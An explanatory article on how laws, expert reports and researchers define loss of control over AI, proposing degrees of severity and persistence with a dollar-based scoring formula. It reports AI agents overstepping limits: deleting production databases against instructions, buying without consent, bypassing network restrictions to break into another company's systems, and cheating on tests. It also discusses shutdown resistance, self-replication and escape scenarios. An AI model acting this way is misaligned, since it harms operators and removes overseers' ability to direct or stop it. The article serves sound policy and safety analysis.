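# Defining loss of control over advanced AI: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control

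## What it means to control an AI system

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct, correct or stop an AI system. Legislators, researchers and AI companies apply the phrase to different events. On a broad reading, it covers a 2025 incident in which a coding assistant wiped a service's entire live database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also covers the extinction of humanity by AI systems that nobody can switch off. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who discuss both cases in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no shared definition that policymakers could use to decide where between the two loss of control begins.

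*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI systems, draws the same contrast. Its trivial case is a chatbot that gets around a guardrail, a rule meant to keep it from giving certain answers. Its catastrophic case is an agent far more intelligent than any human that resists shutdown and acquires resources all over the world. Detecting and responding to these two cases would require different methods.

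Loss of control is hard to define partly because the word "control" is itself unclear. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even authors who discuss the loss at length seldom establish what control consists of. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) offers a short definition, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B so as to bring about the states of the world that A desires. This definition is reasonable, but it combines several abilities, and an operator can have one of them without the others.

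### Directing, modifying, stopping, undoing

Directing an AI system means getting it to do an assigned task within set limits. Modifying it means changing its instructions, its software or the trained model inside it, so that it behaves differently from then on. Stopping it means ending what it is doing now, while undoing means reversing what it has already done.

In the database case, people failed completely to direct the system but could still stop it, and Stix and colleagues describe regaining control there as simple. Restoring deleted data is a separate matter that depends mostly on the backups.

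Stix and colleagues distinguish stopping a harm from undoing it. They compare interrupting a harm to halting a row of dominoes mid-fall, which leaves the fallen pieces still to be stood back up. Other authors include some undoing in their definitions of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank whose definition Bollinger and colleagues quote, includes the operator's ability to "revert the system to a previous safe state". Reverting the system does not reverse its effects on the world, though. If an agent has sent ten thousand emails, an engineer can restore yesterday's version of the agent within a minute, but this does not unsend the emails.

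### Oversight and alignment

Oversight means knowing what a system does, and alignment means that the system pursues the goals people intended for it. Writers often mention both alongside control, and some definitions of loss of control are actually about oversight.

Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and oversight supplies only the sensing. Suppose an agent is assigned to delete old files from a company's servers. An engineer sees in the log that it is deleting the wrong ones and sends a stop command, but the deletions continue. She has oversight but not control. If the stop command works but the log runs an hour late, she has the means to stop the agent but never uses it because she doesn't know that she should.

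*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) classifies failures of control by where the control loop breaks. An operator may give a bad order despite having good information, or the information may be late or corrupted. A correct order may never reach the system, or the system may receive it but not respond as expected. This distinction matters in practice because better monitoring can fix delays in information, but not a system that receives an order and doesn't follow it.

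Now suppose that the file-deleting agent pursues the wrong goal, such as freeing as much disk space as possible, but can only move files into a holding folder that the engineer empties by hand. The agent is misaligned but still under control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developers' objectives is sufficient but not necessary for control, since safety measures may be enough to control an unaligned system. They add that researchers dispute whether any such measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

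Alignment is sufficient for control only if the developers' objectives include being able to change their minds. An agent that faithfully pursued last year's objective and could not be corrected would be aligned with last year's developers but outside the control of this year's. Whether a system is under control also depends on whose control is meant. Uuk and colleagues point out that a model may refuse a user's instruction because its alignment training forbids the act. In that case the user has less control, but the developer's control is intact.

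### Agents, capabilities and propensities

Most of the concern is about AI agents, which can make and carry out plans, use software tools and pursue a goal without a person approving each step. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent's actions often take effect without review. Stix and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to run any code on a machine, which in practice takes the human out of the loop even if someone is formally in charge. Agency comes in degrees, and Uuk and colleagues follow earlier work in dividing it into autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality.

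Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. Its capabilities are what it can do under ideal conditions, when testers have drawn out its best performance and given it all the resources it needs. Its propensities are what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, an agent might be able to copy itself to an outside server but never do so. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a joint statement of research aims, treats propensities as a matter of how often and why systems use capabilities that undermine control.

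A propensity is a tendency, so training can shift it without guaranteeing how the system behaves. OpenAI trained its agent Operator to ask for the user's consent before irreversible actions such as purchases. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user asked Operator only to find the cheapest option, but it bought the item without asking.

Research on propensities is sparse, so Uuk and colleagues concentrate on capabilities, though they concede that the two are sometimes hard to distinguish. They rated 19 empirical studies on eight properties that matter for loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (a system making and maintaining copies of itself). Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious limits, chiefly because the test settings were artificial. The verdict is not an estimate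 of probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

### Misalignment and pure malfunction

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. One source is the difficulty of specifying the goal. Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2022) that people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly in the real world. Even a correct specification may not be enough, because a model can learn a different goal that produced the same behaviour in training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. For example, if all the old files in the training examples were in one folder, the file-deleting agent may have learned to empty that folder, and it will keep doing so even when the folder contains payroll records.

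A system can also fail without pursuing a wrong goal, which Stix and colleagues call pure malfunction. In their example, users asked GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, and the models explained the word "distribute". The string was a token, one of the units into which a language model breaks text, and it was so rare that the models could not process it properly.

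The distinction is less clear in practice. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, received a routine bug to fix. It chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. Bollinger and colleagues describe the system as working as designed. On the definitions above, this looks like mild misalignment, because the software ran without error but did something nobody wanted.

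Stix and colleagues treat misalignment and pure malfunction together as the catalyst of loss of control. They usefully conclude that solving the alignment problem would not remove the risk, because unforeseen malfunctions would remain. They also hold that, all else being equal, loss of control is implausible without one or the other. That seems too strong as a general statement, because the Singapore Consensus allows for the possibility that people will deliberately release highly agentic systems, and people can also give control away to systems that work exactly as intended.

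### How much control to keep

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, distinguishes four types of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without waiting for a command, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

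Explicit control keeps the passenger in charge but may get them killed, while delegated control may be very good for them but leaves them with no control. From this Yampolskiy concludes that people can have control or safety but not both. He argues that the two middle types, implicit and aligned control, don't solve the problem, even though each gives up a little control for a good deal of safety. In his view, partial control is insufficient in most cases, above all with a superintelligence that improves itself, which is the case he sets out to analyse. Uuk and colleagues treat loss of control as the failure of implicit or aligned control, the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

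The *International AI Safety Report*, a recurring review by a large international group of experts, divided loss of control into active and passive forms in its 2025 edition, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. In the active form, AI systems behave in ways that get around or oppose human oversight, whether or not someone designed them to. In the passive form, people hand over important decisions to AI systems because competitors are doing so or because they trust the systems' judgement, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for effective oversight to be practical.

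Most theoretical work concerns the active form. The central argument is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, continued operation and freedom from interference, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek these whatever its final goal is. Uuk and colleagues limit their study to this case because, they argue, a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable.

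Passive loss of control can happen without the system resisting. Bollinger and colleagues found in their expert interviews that as agents prove useful, operators check outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually transfer authority they never meant to give. Because the stop command may work throughout, it is hard to say when passive loss began, and definitions based on a system's disobedience tend to miss it.

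### From a threshold to degrees

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces the worry about machines taking control to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing cited the only time he wrote about the subject. Bollinger and colleagues recount that the early literature on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a single threshold. In this view, once a system is capable enough, people either keep control of it or lose it, and losing it puts humanity's existence at risk.

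Yampolskiy writes that where the possible impact is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety", and that there may be only one chance to solve the hardest version of the problem. A scale of control is of little use to someone planning for a single irreversible event. Yet on his account, losing control to AI means only that people are no longer in charge, which need not mean existential risk.

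The threshold view suited a time when the systems were hypothetical. It treats a deleted database or a 13-hour outage as irrelevant, and it excludes a severe event that people eventually bring to an end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that loss of control scenarios differ in how severe and widespread their effects are and in how quickly they unfold. Legislators had also begun to write loss of control into laws that require companies to assess or report it, but under the threshold view companies would have nothing to report, because no system has crossed the threshold.

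Stix and colleagues worry that officials might raise the alarm over trivial failures until nobody listens, or miss the early signs of a serious one. They therefore propose a scale of three degrees (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), ordered by the severity of the harm and the difficulty of stopping it. Chin and colleagues also reject the view that control is all or nothing. They argue that it varies with who holds it and at what level, so a company may lose control of one operation while keeping control of the larger goal that the operation served.

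## How laws and expert reports define loss of control

Official definitions of loss of control each set a single threshold rather than distinguishing degrees, and that threshold varies widely across nine documents from 2024 to 2026. One definition counts an AI system as out of control if it acts against an instruction, while another says people lose control only when a system escapes everything they do to contain it.

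### Nine definitions

Three of the documents relate to legislation. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists loss of control as one of four specified systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and the drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies.

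California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in 2025, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models must identify, respond to and report. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act the same year. The bill would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

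The other six documents are expert reports and statements. They include the 2025 editions of the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, and a statement that scientists and company staff signed in Shanghai in 2025 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The Gladstone Action Plan (2024) is a set of proposals for the US government. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a report for the research organisation RAND on how governments should prepare for an emergency.

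The newest definition comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. In September 2026 the panel published a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and gave the definition in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is an advance unedited version, so its wording may still change.

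Stix and colleagues collected most of the earlier definitions. The table uses their quotations from the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore, Shanghai and Gladstone texts and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and their description of SB 53.

| Document | What counts as loss of control | Systems it applies to | Does the deleted database of 2025 count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The most advanced general-purpose models | Yes, if read literally |
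| International AI Safety Report (2025) | Systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | General-purpose AI | No |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | Systems operate outside human control, again with "no clear path" to regaining it | Advanced AI, such as artificial general intelligence | No |
| Shanghai statement (2025) | Systems operate outside anyone's control, "posing catastrophic and existential risks" | General-purpose AI | No |
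| Somani and colleagues, for RAND (2025) | Human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" a system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results | Autonomous, general-purpose AI | Unclear |
| Gladstone Action Plan (2024) | A system "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | Future AI that is capable enough to escape | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | A system does any of seven things, such as acting against instructions, exceeding its intended scope or subverting shutdown | Any AI system | Yes, if read literally |
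| California SB 53 (2025) | One kind of "critical safety incident" | Frontier developers' models | Only if it is a critical incident |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) | People "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system | Autonomous AI systems | Yes, if read literally |

The EU and UN definitions describe what people can no longer do. The International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus, the Shanghai statement and the Gladstone plan describe a system that is outside anyone's control. People can lose an ability partly or briefly, but it is much harder for a system to be outside anyone's control only briefly.

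The EU Code defines loss of control as a risk rather than an event. A company that signs it has to assess how people might lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down its model in the future. Applying the definition to a past incident stretches it a little, but that is the natural way to find out what it covers.

### The deleted database

The coding assistant that wiped a production database in 2025, despite an instruction to change nothing, belonged to Replit, a software platform.

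The EU definition joins its three verbs with "or", so losing any one of the three abilities counts as loss of control. The user could not direct the assistant, because a plain instruction did not stop it. On a literal reading, the case therefore qualifies, even though nobody lost the ability to shut the assistant down or modify it. Stix and colleagues accept that a broad reading would include the case, and note that the same reasoning would also include a model that cheats on a test to get a high score, because its user can't reliably get it to do the task.

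Two words in the EU definition, "reliably" and "losing", could support a narrower reading. The Code sets no acceptable failure rate for "reliably". Whether an assistant that follows 999 out of 1,000 instructions is reliable depends on what the remaining instruction was meant to protect. "Losing" implies that people had the ability before. If coding assistants had never followed instructions dependably, their users never had that ability and could not lose it.

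The context also points towards a narrower reading. Under the Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and readers in doubt should consider the probability and severity of harm. Stix and colleagues conclude that the Code was probably not meant to cover failures this small.

The UN definition gives much the same result. It replaces "modify" with "constrain", and an instruction may or may not count as a constraint. If it does, the assistant broke it. A security engineer might say that a real constraint would have been an account without permission to delete anything, because the assistant could not have ignored that. The user failed to direct the assistant on either reading.

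The Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers the database case most clearly. The assistant behaved contrary to its instruction and deviated from a rule its operator had set, which satisfies two of the bill's seven alternatives when one would be enough. Only the last alternative mentions harm, and it covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". If the harm requirement applies only to that alternative, as the wording allows, the bill also covers a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked for three, which the senators are very unlikely to have intended. If "otherwise" extends the requirement to all seven, the bill does not cover the database case, because the loss harmed a company and not humanity.

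The International AI Safety Report excludes the case because the assistant never operated outside of anyone's control and regaining control was simple. The Singapore Consensus excludes it for the same reasons, and its example of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) suggests that it is about a different kind of system. The Shanghai statement has no clause about recovery, but it also excludes the case, because a coding assistant that its operator can switch off is not outside of anyone's control and does not pose an existential risk. The case also falls far short of the Gladstone plan's definition.

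RAND's definition is harder to apply. Oversight failed to constrain the assistant, and the result was unintended, but whether it was "potentially catastrophic" depends on whether similar hypothetical cases count. Losing this database could hardly have become a catastrophe, but the same disobedience in an agent with access to a hospital's records might have. It is similarly unclear whether the case meets SB 53's definition, which requires a critical safety incident. Losing a database that its owner can restore from a backup does not seem like one.

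### Whether a costly recovery is a "clear path"

The International AI Safety Report's definition clearly excludes the database case because people regained control at once. Stix and colleagues observe that the words "no clear path to regaining control" leave open whether the definition covers a system that people do eventually stop, but only after weeks of work and at enormous expense.

In a published scenario called CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. Stix and colleagues hold that this fits the report's definition because the administrators had no clear path to regaining control, even though they eventually did.

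A path back can be unclear because nobody knows a method that would work, or it can be known but so harmful that nobody wants to take it. Suppose an agent has spread through a country's hospital networks, and switching off every server would certainly end it but leave the hospitals without records for a month. The path is clear, so on the wording alone this is not loss of control. Now suppose the engineers don't know where the agent's copies are, and they find the last one after a month of searching. For most of that month they had no clear path, so the definition fits.

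A slow and costly recovery therefore satisfies the phrase only if people could not see at the time how they would recover. Stix and colleagues read the definition more broadly, to include cases where regaining control is possible but very difficult and costly. Their reading is probably closer to the report's intended meaning, since it would be odd to describe the hospital case as under control, but they acknowledge that it requires some interpretation.

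A test that depends on what people can see has a further problem. The engineers may believe on Monday that they have no way to regain control and then find one on Thursday, so someone could later say that a path existed all along. Officials deciding on Monday whether to declare an emergency can't know that, so for their purposes the phrase has to refer to what people know at the time.

The EU Code is more explicit about how hard a change is to reverse, but only in its general account of systemic risks, not in its definition of loss of control. It lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" as a characteristic that can contribute to a risk being systemic but isn't required. This covers both permanent changes and lasting ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

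*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, a Eurasia Review opinion piece about military uses of AI, instead proposes that control has failed for an operation if accountable people can't prevent, interrupt or contain a system's consequential unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps issuing changes through a separate service until they can no longer be cancelled safely. People may well regain control of the agent an hour later, but that would be too late for the operation.

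This is easier to apply than "no clear path", because planners can set the deadline before an operation begins. But many more events then count as loss of control. When an action takes effect in a second, almost nobody can interrupt it in time, so people have to prevent it.

### How capable the system has to be

Stix and colleagues found that some researchers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than people, and others to superintelligence. Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". This avoids naming a level of intelligence that could be wrong, but it is nearly circular, because any machine that escapes control was evidently capable enough to do so. The Gladstone plan's "so capable that it escapes" has the same weakness.

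The EU Code comes closest to setting a measurable threshold. It applies to models at least as capable as the most advanced ones, and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations, a count of the arithmetic used in training, meets this standard. The Code's drafters warned that hundreds of models might pass that figure within a few years. The Code's coverage of the database case depends on which model the assistant ran on, which has little to do with how the deletion happened.

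The assistant needed only permission to delete the database, not special intelligence. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, argues that people could lose control when a system has a misaligned goal, is able to pursue it, and operates in an environment that doesn't prevent it from doing so. On this account, "sufficiently capable" means capable relative to the safeguards, so a mediocre system with weak safeguards may qualify even though a threshold based on training alone would miss it.

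The International AI Safety Report, the Shanghai statement and RAND's definition cover only general-purpose AI. They therefore exclude a trading program that can only buy and sell shares and that ignores its limits, however much money it loses. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes the program because it covers any AI system, and the UN definition probably does too if the program acts autonomously.

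### Lost oversight and gradual loss

Most of the nine definitions refer to control, but RAND's refers to oversight. So does METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which Stix and colleagues quote as describing systems that operate "beyond human oversight". If oversight means knowing what a system does, a system can be beyond oversight while people can still control it. Suppose a company forgets about an agent that sorts its invoices, and the agent works correctly for a year without anyone looking at it. It has been beyond oversight all that time, but anyone who remembered it could have quickly switched it off.

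In RAND's definition, the difference is smaller than it looks. The definition requires that oversight fail to "adequately constrain" the system, and constraining a system involves more than watching it. The forgotten invoice agent would probably not count as loss of control, because it stayed within its task.

A more important difference is whether a definition describes the AI system or the humans. All seven alternatives in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill describe something the AI system does, such as pursuing a different goal or altering its own safety rules. In passive loss of control the system may do none of these things, so the bill would not cover it. The EU definition can cover it because it describes "humans losing the ability", however they lose it. For example, a ministry that has dismissed everyone who understood its benefit payments may no longer be able to direct or shut down the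 model that makes them.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, describes a related distinction in the literature between decisive and accumulative loss of control. A decisive loss is an open and quick takeover. In an accumulative loss, threats and weaknesses build up over years until some event triggers the loss. The International AI Safety Report's wording fits both, but only at the end of the process, so it doesn't help determine how far an accumulative loss has progressed.

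### Whether harm has to follow

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server where nobody can reach it, and then does nothing. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, people have lost control of it, because the definition doesn't require harm. The UN definition leads to the same conclusion. RAND's definition requires consequences, so under it people haven't lost control, at least not yet. Under the Shanghai statement, the case might count as loss of control, because the statement requires risks and an inactive copy might pose them.

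Barrett and colleagues explain the disagreement in terms of hazards. The more common view is that loss of control puts a system into a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm, much as a car with failed brakes is hazardous before it hits anything. Some authors instead treat loss of control as itself a harm. Barrett and colleagues report one version of this view, in which losing control over an AI is a psychological harm that people should prevent whatever else follows.

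The hazard view seems better for most purposes. It lets officials say that control is gone before anyone is hurt, when saying so is useful. It also allows that a system outside human control might do no harm, or even some good. Stix and colleagues set such outcomes aside and use "loss of control scenario" only for bad ones. This suits a study of threats, but their scale therefore measures the consequences of losing control rather than the loss itself.

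### Whether it has already happened

According to The Korea Times in *AI industry debate* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. The report uses the term in a demanding sense, as the 2025 edition did, so a system that merely ignores an instruction would not qualify.

Russell disagrees, at least in his wording. He told a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to *‘Significant loss of control’* in Hindustan Times. His example was the incident that the UN panel's brief examines. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

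The two claims are compatible if Russell means something like the EU or UN definition. Operators had plainly failed to direct or constrain those agents, but they did stop the agents, so there was a path to regaining control. A politician who hears only the headlines will think that experts disagree about the facts, when much of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means.

The position of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is not quite consistent. The incident seems to meet the panel's definition of loss of control, because the agents got past the restrictions meant to contain them. Yet the panel presents it as a warning of "one possible route to loss of human control", as though control had not yet been lost. The panel also says that it does not predict "severe" loss of control, which implies that there is a milder kind, although its definition does not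 allow for one.

### False alarms and missed warnings

An overly broad definition produces false alarms. If companies ran a million agent tasks a day and the agent broke an instruction in one of every ten thousand, an agency that applied the Hawley–Blumenthal wording literally would face a hundred cases of loss of control every day, and its staff would soon stop reading them. Stix and colleagues fear that people more widely, after hearing too many such alarms, could dismiss even serious loss of control as a remote and speculative threat.

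If officials use too narrow a definition and wait until there is no clear path to regaining control, they will recognise the event when they can do least about it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A narrow definition also allows a company to say, truthfully, that it has never lost control of a model, even if its agents have broken out of several tests.

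Some small failures are more informative than others, which makes the choice harder. The UN brief, as quoted by Common Dreams in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes ordinary mistakes from misalignment. A system that misunderstands a request or lacks knowledge will usually do better as it becomes more competent, but greater competence can make matters worse when a system's actions consistently work towards a goal that conflicts with the user's.

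If the Replit assistant misunderstood its instruction, its deletion of the database is weak evidence about what more capable systems will do. If it understood the instruction and overrode it to pursue some other goal, the deletion is a warning about those systems. The EU and Hawley–Blumenthal definitions include both cases and the International AI Safety Report's excludes both, so none of them singles out the second case, which is the one people should worry about.

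Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with AI developers on a clear definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on which capabilities or warning signs matter most. Stix and colleagues looked to other industries for help, but "loss of control" has several meanings even within a single industry, such as aviation or nuclear power.

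A shared definition would stop people from meaning different things by the same term, as Russell and the International AI Safety Report seem to. A definition alone would still leave a trade-off between false alarms and missed warnings, because any single threshold that excludes more trivial cases will also exclude some early signs. The Eurasia Review article distinguishes between an incorrect recommendation, an unauthorised action, a failed intervention and a system that nobody can bring back under control. An engineer should investigate an unauthorised action even if it did no damage, while a government would want far stronger evidence before shutting down a data centre.

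## Severity and persistence, the two scales behind the three degrees

Stix and colleagues replace a single threshold with several degrees, which they measure by severity and persistence, two features they found in every loss-of-control scenario they reviewed. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult the event is to interrupt.

### What the two scales measure

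Severity combines how many people an event affects with how badly it affects them. An event that mildly inconveniences ten million people and one that kills a hundred might be equally severe, depending on how many inconveniences are as bad as one death. The definition does not specify that number, so anyone choosing a unit of severity has to specify it.

Persistence concerns what Stix and colleagues call the harm trajectory, the course that the damage takes once it has begun. It covers how difficult it is to prevent the AI system from taking further unintended actions that cause harm, and how difficult it is to interrupt the harmful process that the system has already started. It does not include repairing the damage.

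Suppose an AI system designs a virus and tricks a laboratory into releasing it. If engineers switch the system off the next morning, it can do nothing more, but the virus keeps spreading. Now suppose an agent has copied itself to rented servers in thirty countries and steals from a different bank account every hour. Each theft is over in a second, so there is no process to interrupt, but preventing the next theft means finding every copy. Both events seem persistent, the first because the harm is hard to stop once it has started and the second because it is hard to keep from happening again. Stix and colleagues don't say how to combine these two parts of persistence, so it is unclear whether an event is as persistent as its harder part or somewhere in between.

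### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues built their scale by reviewing 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. Most of these works discuss where AI progress might lead and which capabilities could undermine control. They then applied three filters.

They first looked for causal detail, counting a passage as a scenario if it explained how an outcome came about through a detailed story or logical argument. A story about power companies that hand the grid over to AI systems with the wrong objective qualified, as did a five-premise argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung that AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100. A statement that AI might cause a disaster, with no explanation of how, would not have qualified.

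Next they asked whether each scenario involved loss of control. They used four definitions, from the EU Code of Practice, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, since most of the works never use the phrase, probably because it is fairly new. A scenario counted if at least one definition could reasonably cover it, and 40 scenarios did.

This filter is broad because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers any AI system that pursues a goal nobody intended. In one scenario that passed, an email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful. People take years to notice the problem, and nobody tries and fails to stop the assistant. Including this scenario would be hard to justify under the International AI Safety Report's "no clear path" definition alone.

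The last filter was concreteness, which required the authors to put a price on the outcome. They either matched it to a published estimate for the same or a very similar event or made a rough calculation themselves. Each method accounted for half of the scenarios that passed. For a pandemic scenario, for example, they assumed a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and averaged two estimates of what COVID-19 cost. For a blackout scenario, they multiplied the amount of electricity people would lose by an estimate of its value to them. They left out scenarios that were too uncertain for a single figure to mean much.

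Stix and colleagues sorted the twelve remaining scenarios into threat categories by outcome, because most have several causes that are hard to separate. The table lists their estimates, with scores on the 100-point scale explained below.

| Threat category | Scenarios | Estimated loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 4 | $543.5 trillion each | 100 |
| Engineered pandemic | 2 | $120 trillion and $14.4 trillion | 96 and 89 |
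| Economic disruption | 1 | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| Disruption of critical national infrastructure | 2 | $13.3 trillion and $2.26 trillion | 89 and 84 |
| Large-scale conflict or war | 1 | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Human manipulation | 1 | $6.32 billion | 66 |
| Cybersecurity incident | 1 | $3 billion | 64 |

The sample is small and less varied than it looks. The 12 scenarios come from only eight works, and half come from just two, a 2023 study of societal-scale risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell and a 2025 essay by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. Any conclusion about the literature drawn from the chart therefore depends heavily on which scenarios these four people chose to write.

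The concreteness filter also favours some outcomes over others. Extinction is unusually easy to price because it affects everyone, which could explain why a third of the scenarios end in it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted the sample, and suggest that future researchers might instead price whatever happens immediately before extinction. Small failures are probably underrepresented, since few people would write a detailed scenario about one.

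### Why economic loss stands in for both

Stix and colleagues use economic loss as a proxy for severity because a disaster that harms more people, or harms them more, tends to cost more. They cite research on the cost of power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes, and note that economists often express the damage from climate change and pollution in money. Economic estimates are also standardised and easy to find.

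Their argument for persistence has more steps. People usually struggle to interrupt a harmful event because they lack technical knowledge or other resources, or because they fail to coordinate. These obstacles take time to overcome, and the total damage grows while the harm continues. To support this last step, they cite evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises do more economic damage than shorter ones.

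The argument for severity is reasonable if nobody expects much precision. Its main weakness is that economic loss depends on what people own and earn as well as on how badly they are hurt. A flood in a rich city can cost more than one that kills ten times as many people in a poor region. Using dollars settles how to weigh many small harms against a few great ones, but the weights depend partly on wealth, which is not part of the definition of severity.

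The argument for persistence is weaker. The evidence comes from comparing events of the same kind, such as long and short blackouts, but the 12 scenarios include wars, thefts and epidemics. The total cost of an event is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the number of days, so a total of $10 billion could mean $10 billion in one day or $100 million a day for a hundred days. Duration is also only a rough guide to how hard a harm is to stop, since some harms last because nobody is trying to stop them.

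Some of the estimates also leave out duration, which was the reason for treating cost as a sign of persistence. In the email scenario the harm builds up over years, but the estimate of $6.32 billion covers only one year. In the economic disruption scenario, people shut down a harmful network of automated companies and then face decades of economic dislocation. Stix and colleagues price this at 15 percent of one year's world output, based on how far output fell in the first three years of the Great Depression. If the world lost that much every year for twenty years, the total would be about $334 trillion, more than 60 percent of their estimate for human extinction. They describe both estimates as conservative, which is sensible for estimating severity, but a one-year estimate would be the same whether the harm lasted one year or twenty.

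The dollar estimates are also inconsistent in what they measure. In the economic disruption scenario, the $16.7 trillion is largely the cost of the shutdown itself, while in most of the other scenarios the estimate is the cost of the damage that the AI systems do. Either figure could be useful, but the cost of stopping a system is closer to persistence and the cost of the damage is closer to severity.

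### The formula

The estimates range from a few billion dollars to hundreds of trillions, so Stix and colleagues plot their logarithms. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which one has to raise 10 to get that number. For example, the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. They convert a loss in dollars into a score as follows:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A loss of $550 trillion (5.5 × 10^14 dollars), slightly more than the estimated loss from human extinction, has a logarithm of about 14.74 and scores 100. A loss of one dollar scores 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

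The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. The base-10 logarithm of that figure is about 9.15. Dividing that by 14.74 and multiplying by 100 gives a score of about 62. By the same calculation, the $3 billion cybersecurity incident scores about 64 and the $16.7 trillion economic disruption scores about 90.

Because the scale is logarithmic, making a loss ten times larger always adds about 6.8 points, and doubling it adds about 2, whether from $1 to $2 or from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. On a linear scale from zero to $550 trillion, the economic disruption would score 3 instead of 90, and the $1.4 billion line would be indistinguishable from zero. Some compression is therefore needed to make all the scenarios visible on one chart.

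The drawback is that very large differences look small. The economic disruption scores 90 and extinction scores 100, even though the estimate for extinction is more than thirty times higher. Uncertainty also looks smaller than it is. For CyberChain Reaction, the scenario in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, the upper estimate of $25.4 trillion is about twenty times the lower estimate of $1.28 trillion, but their scores are 91 and 82.

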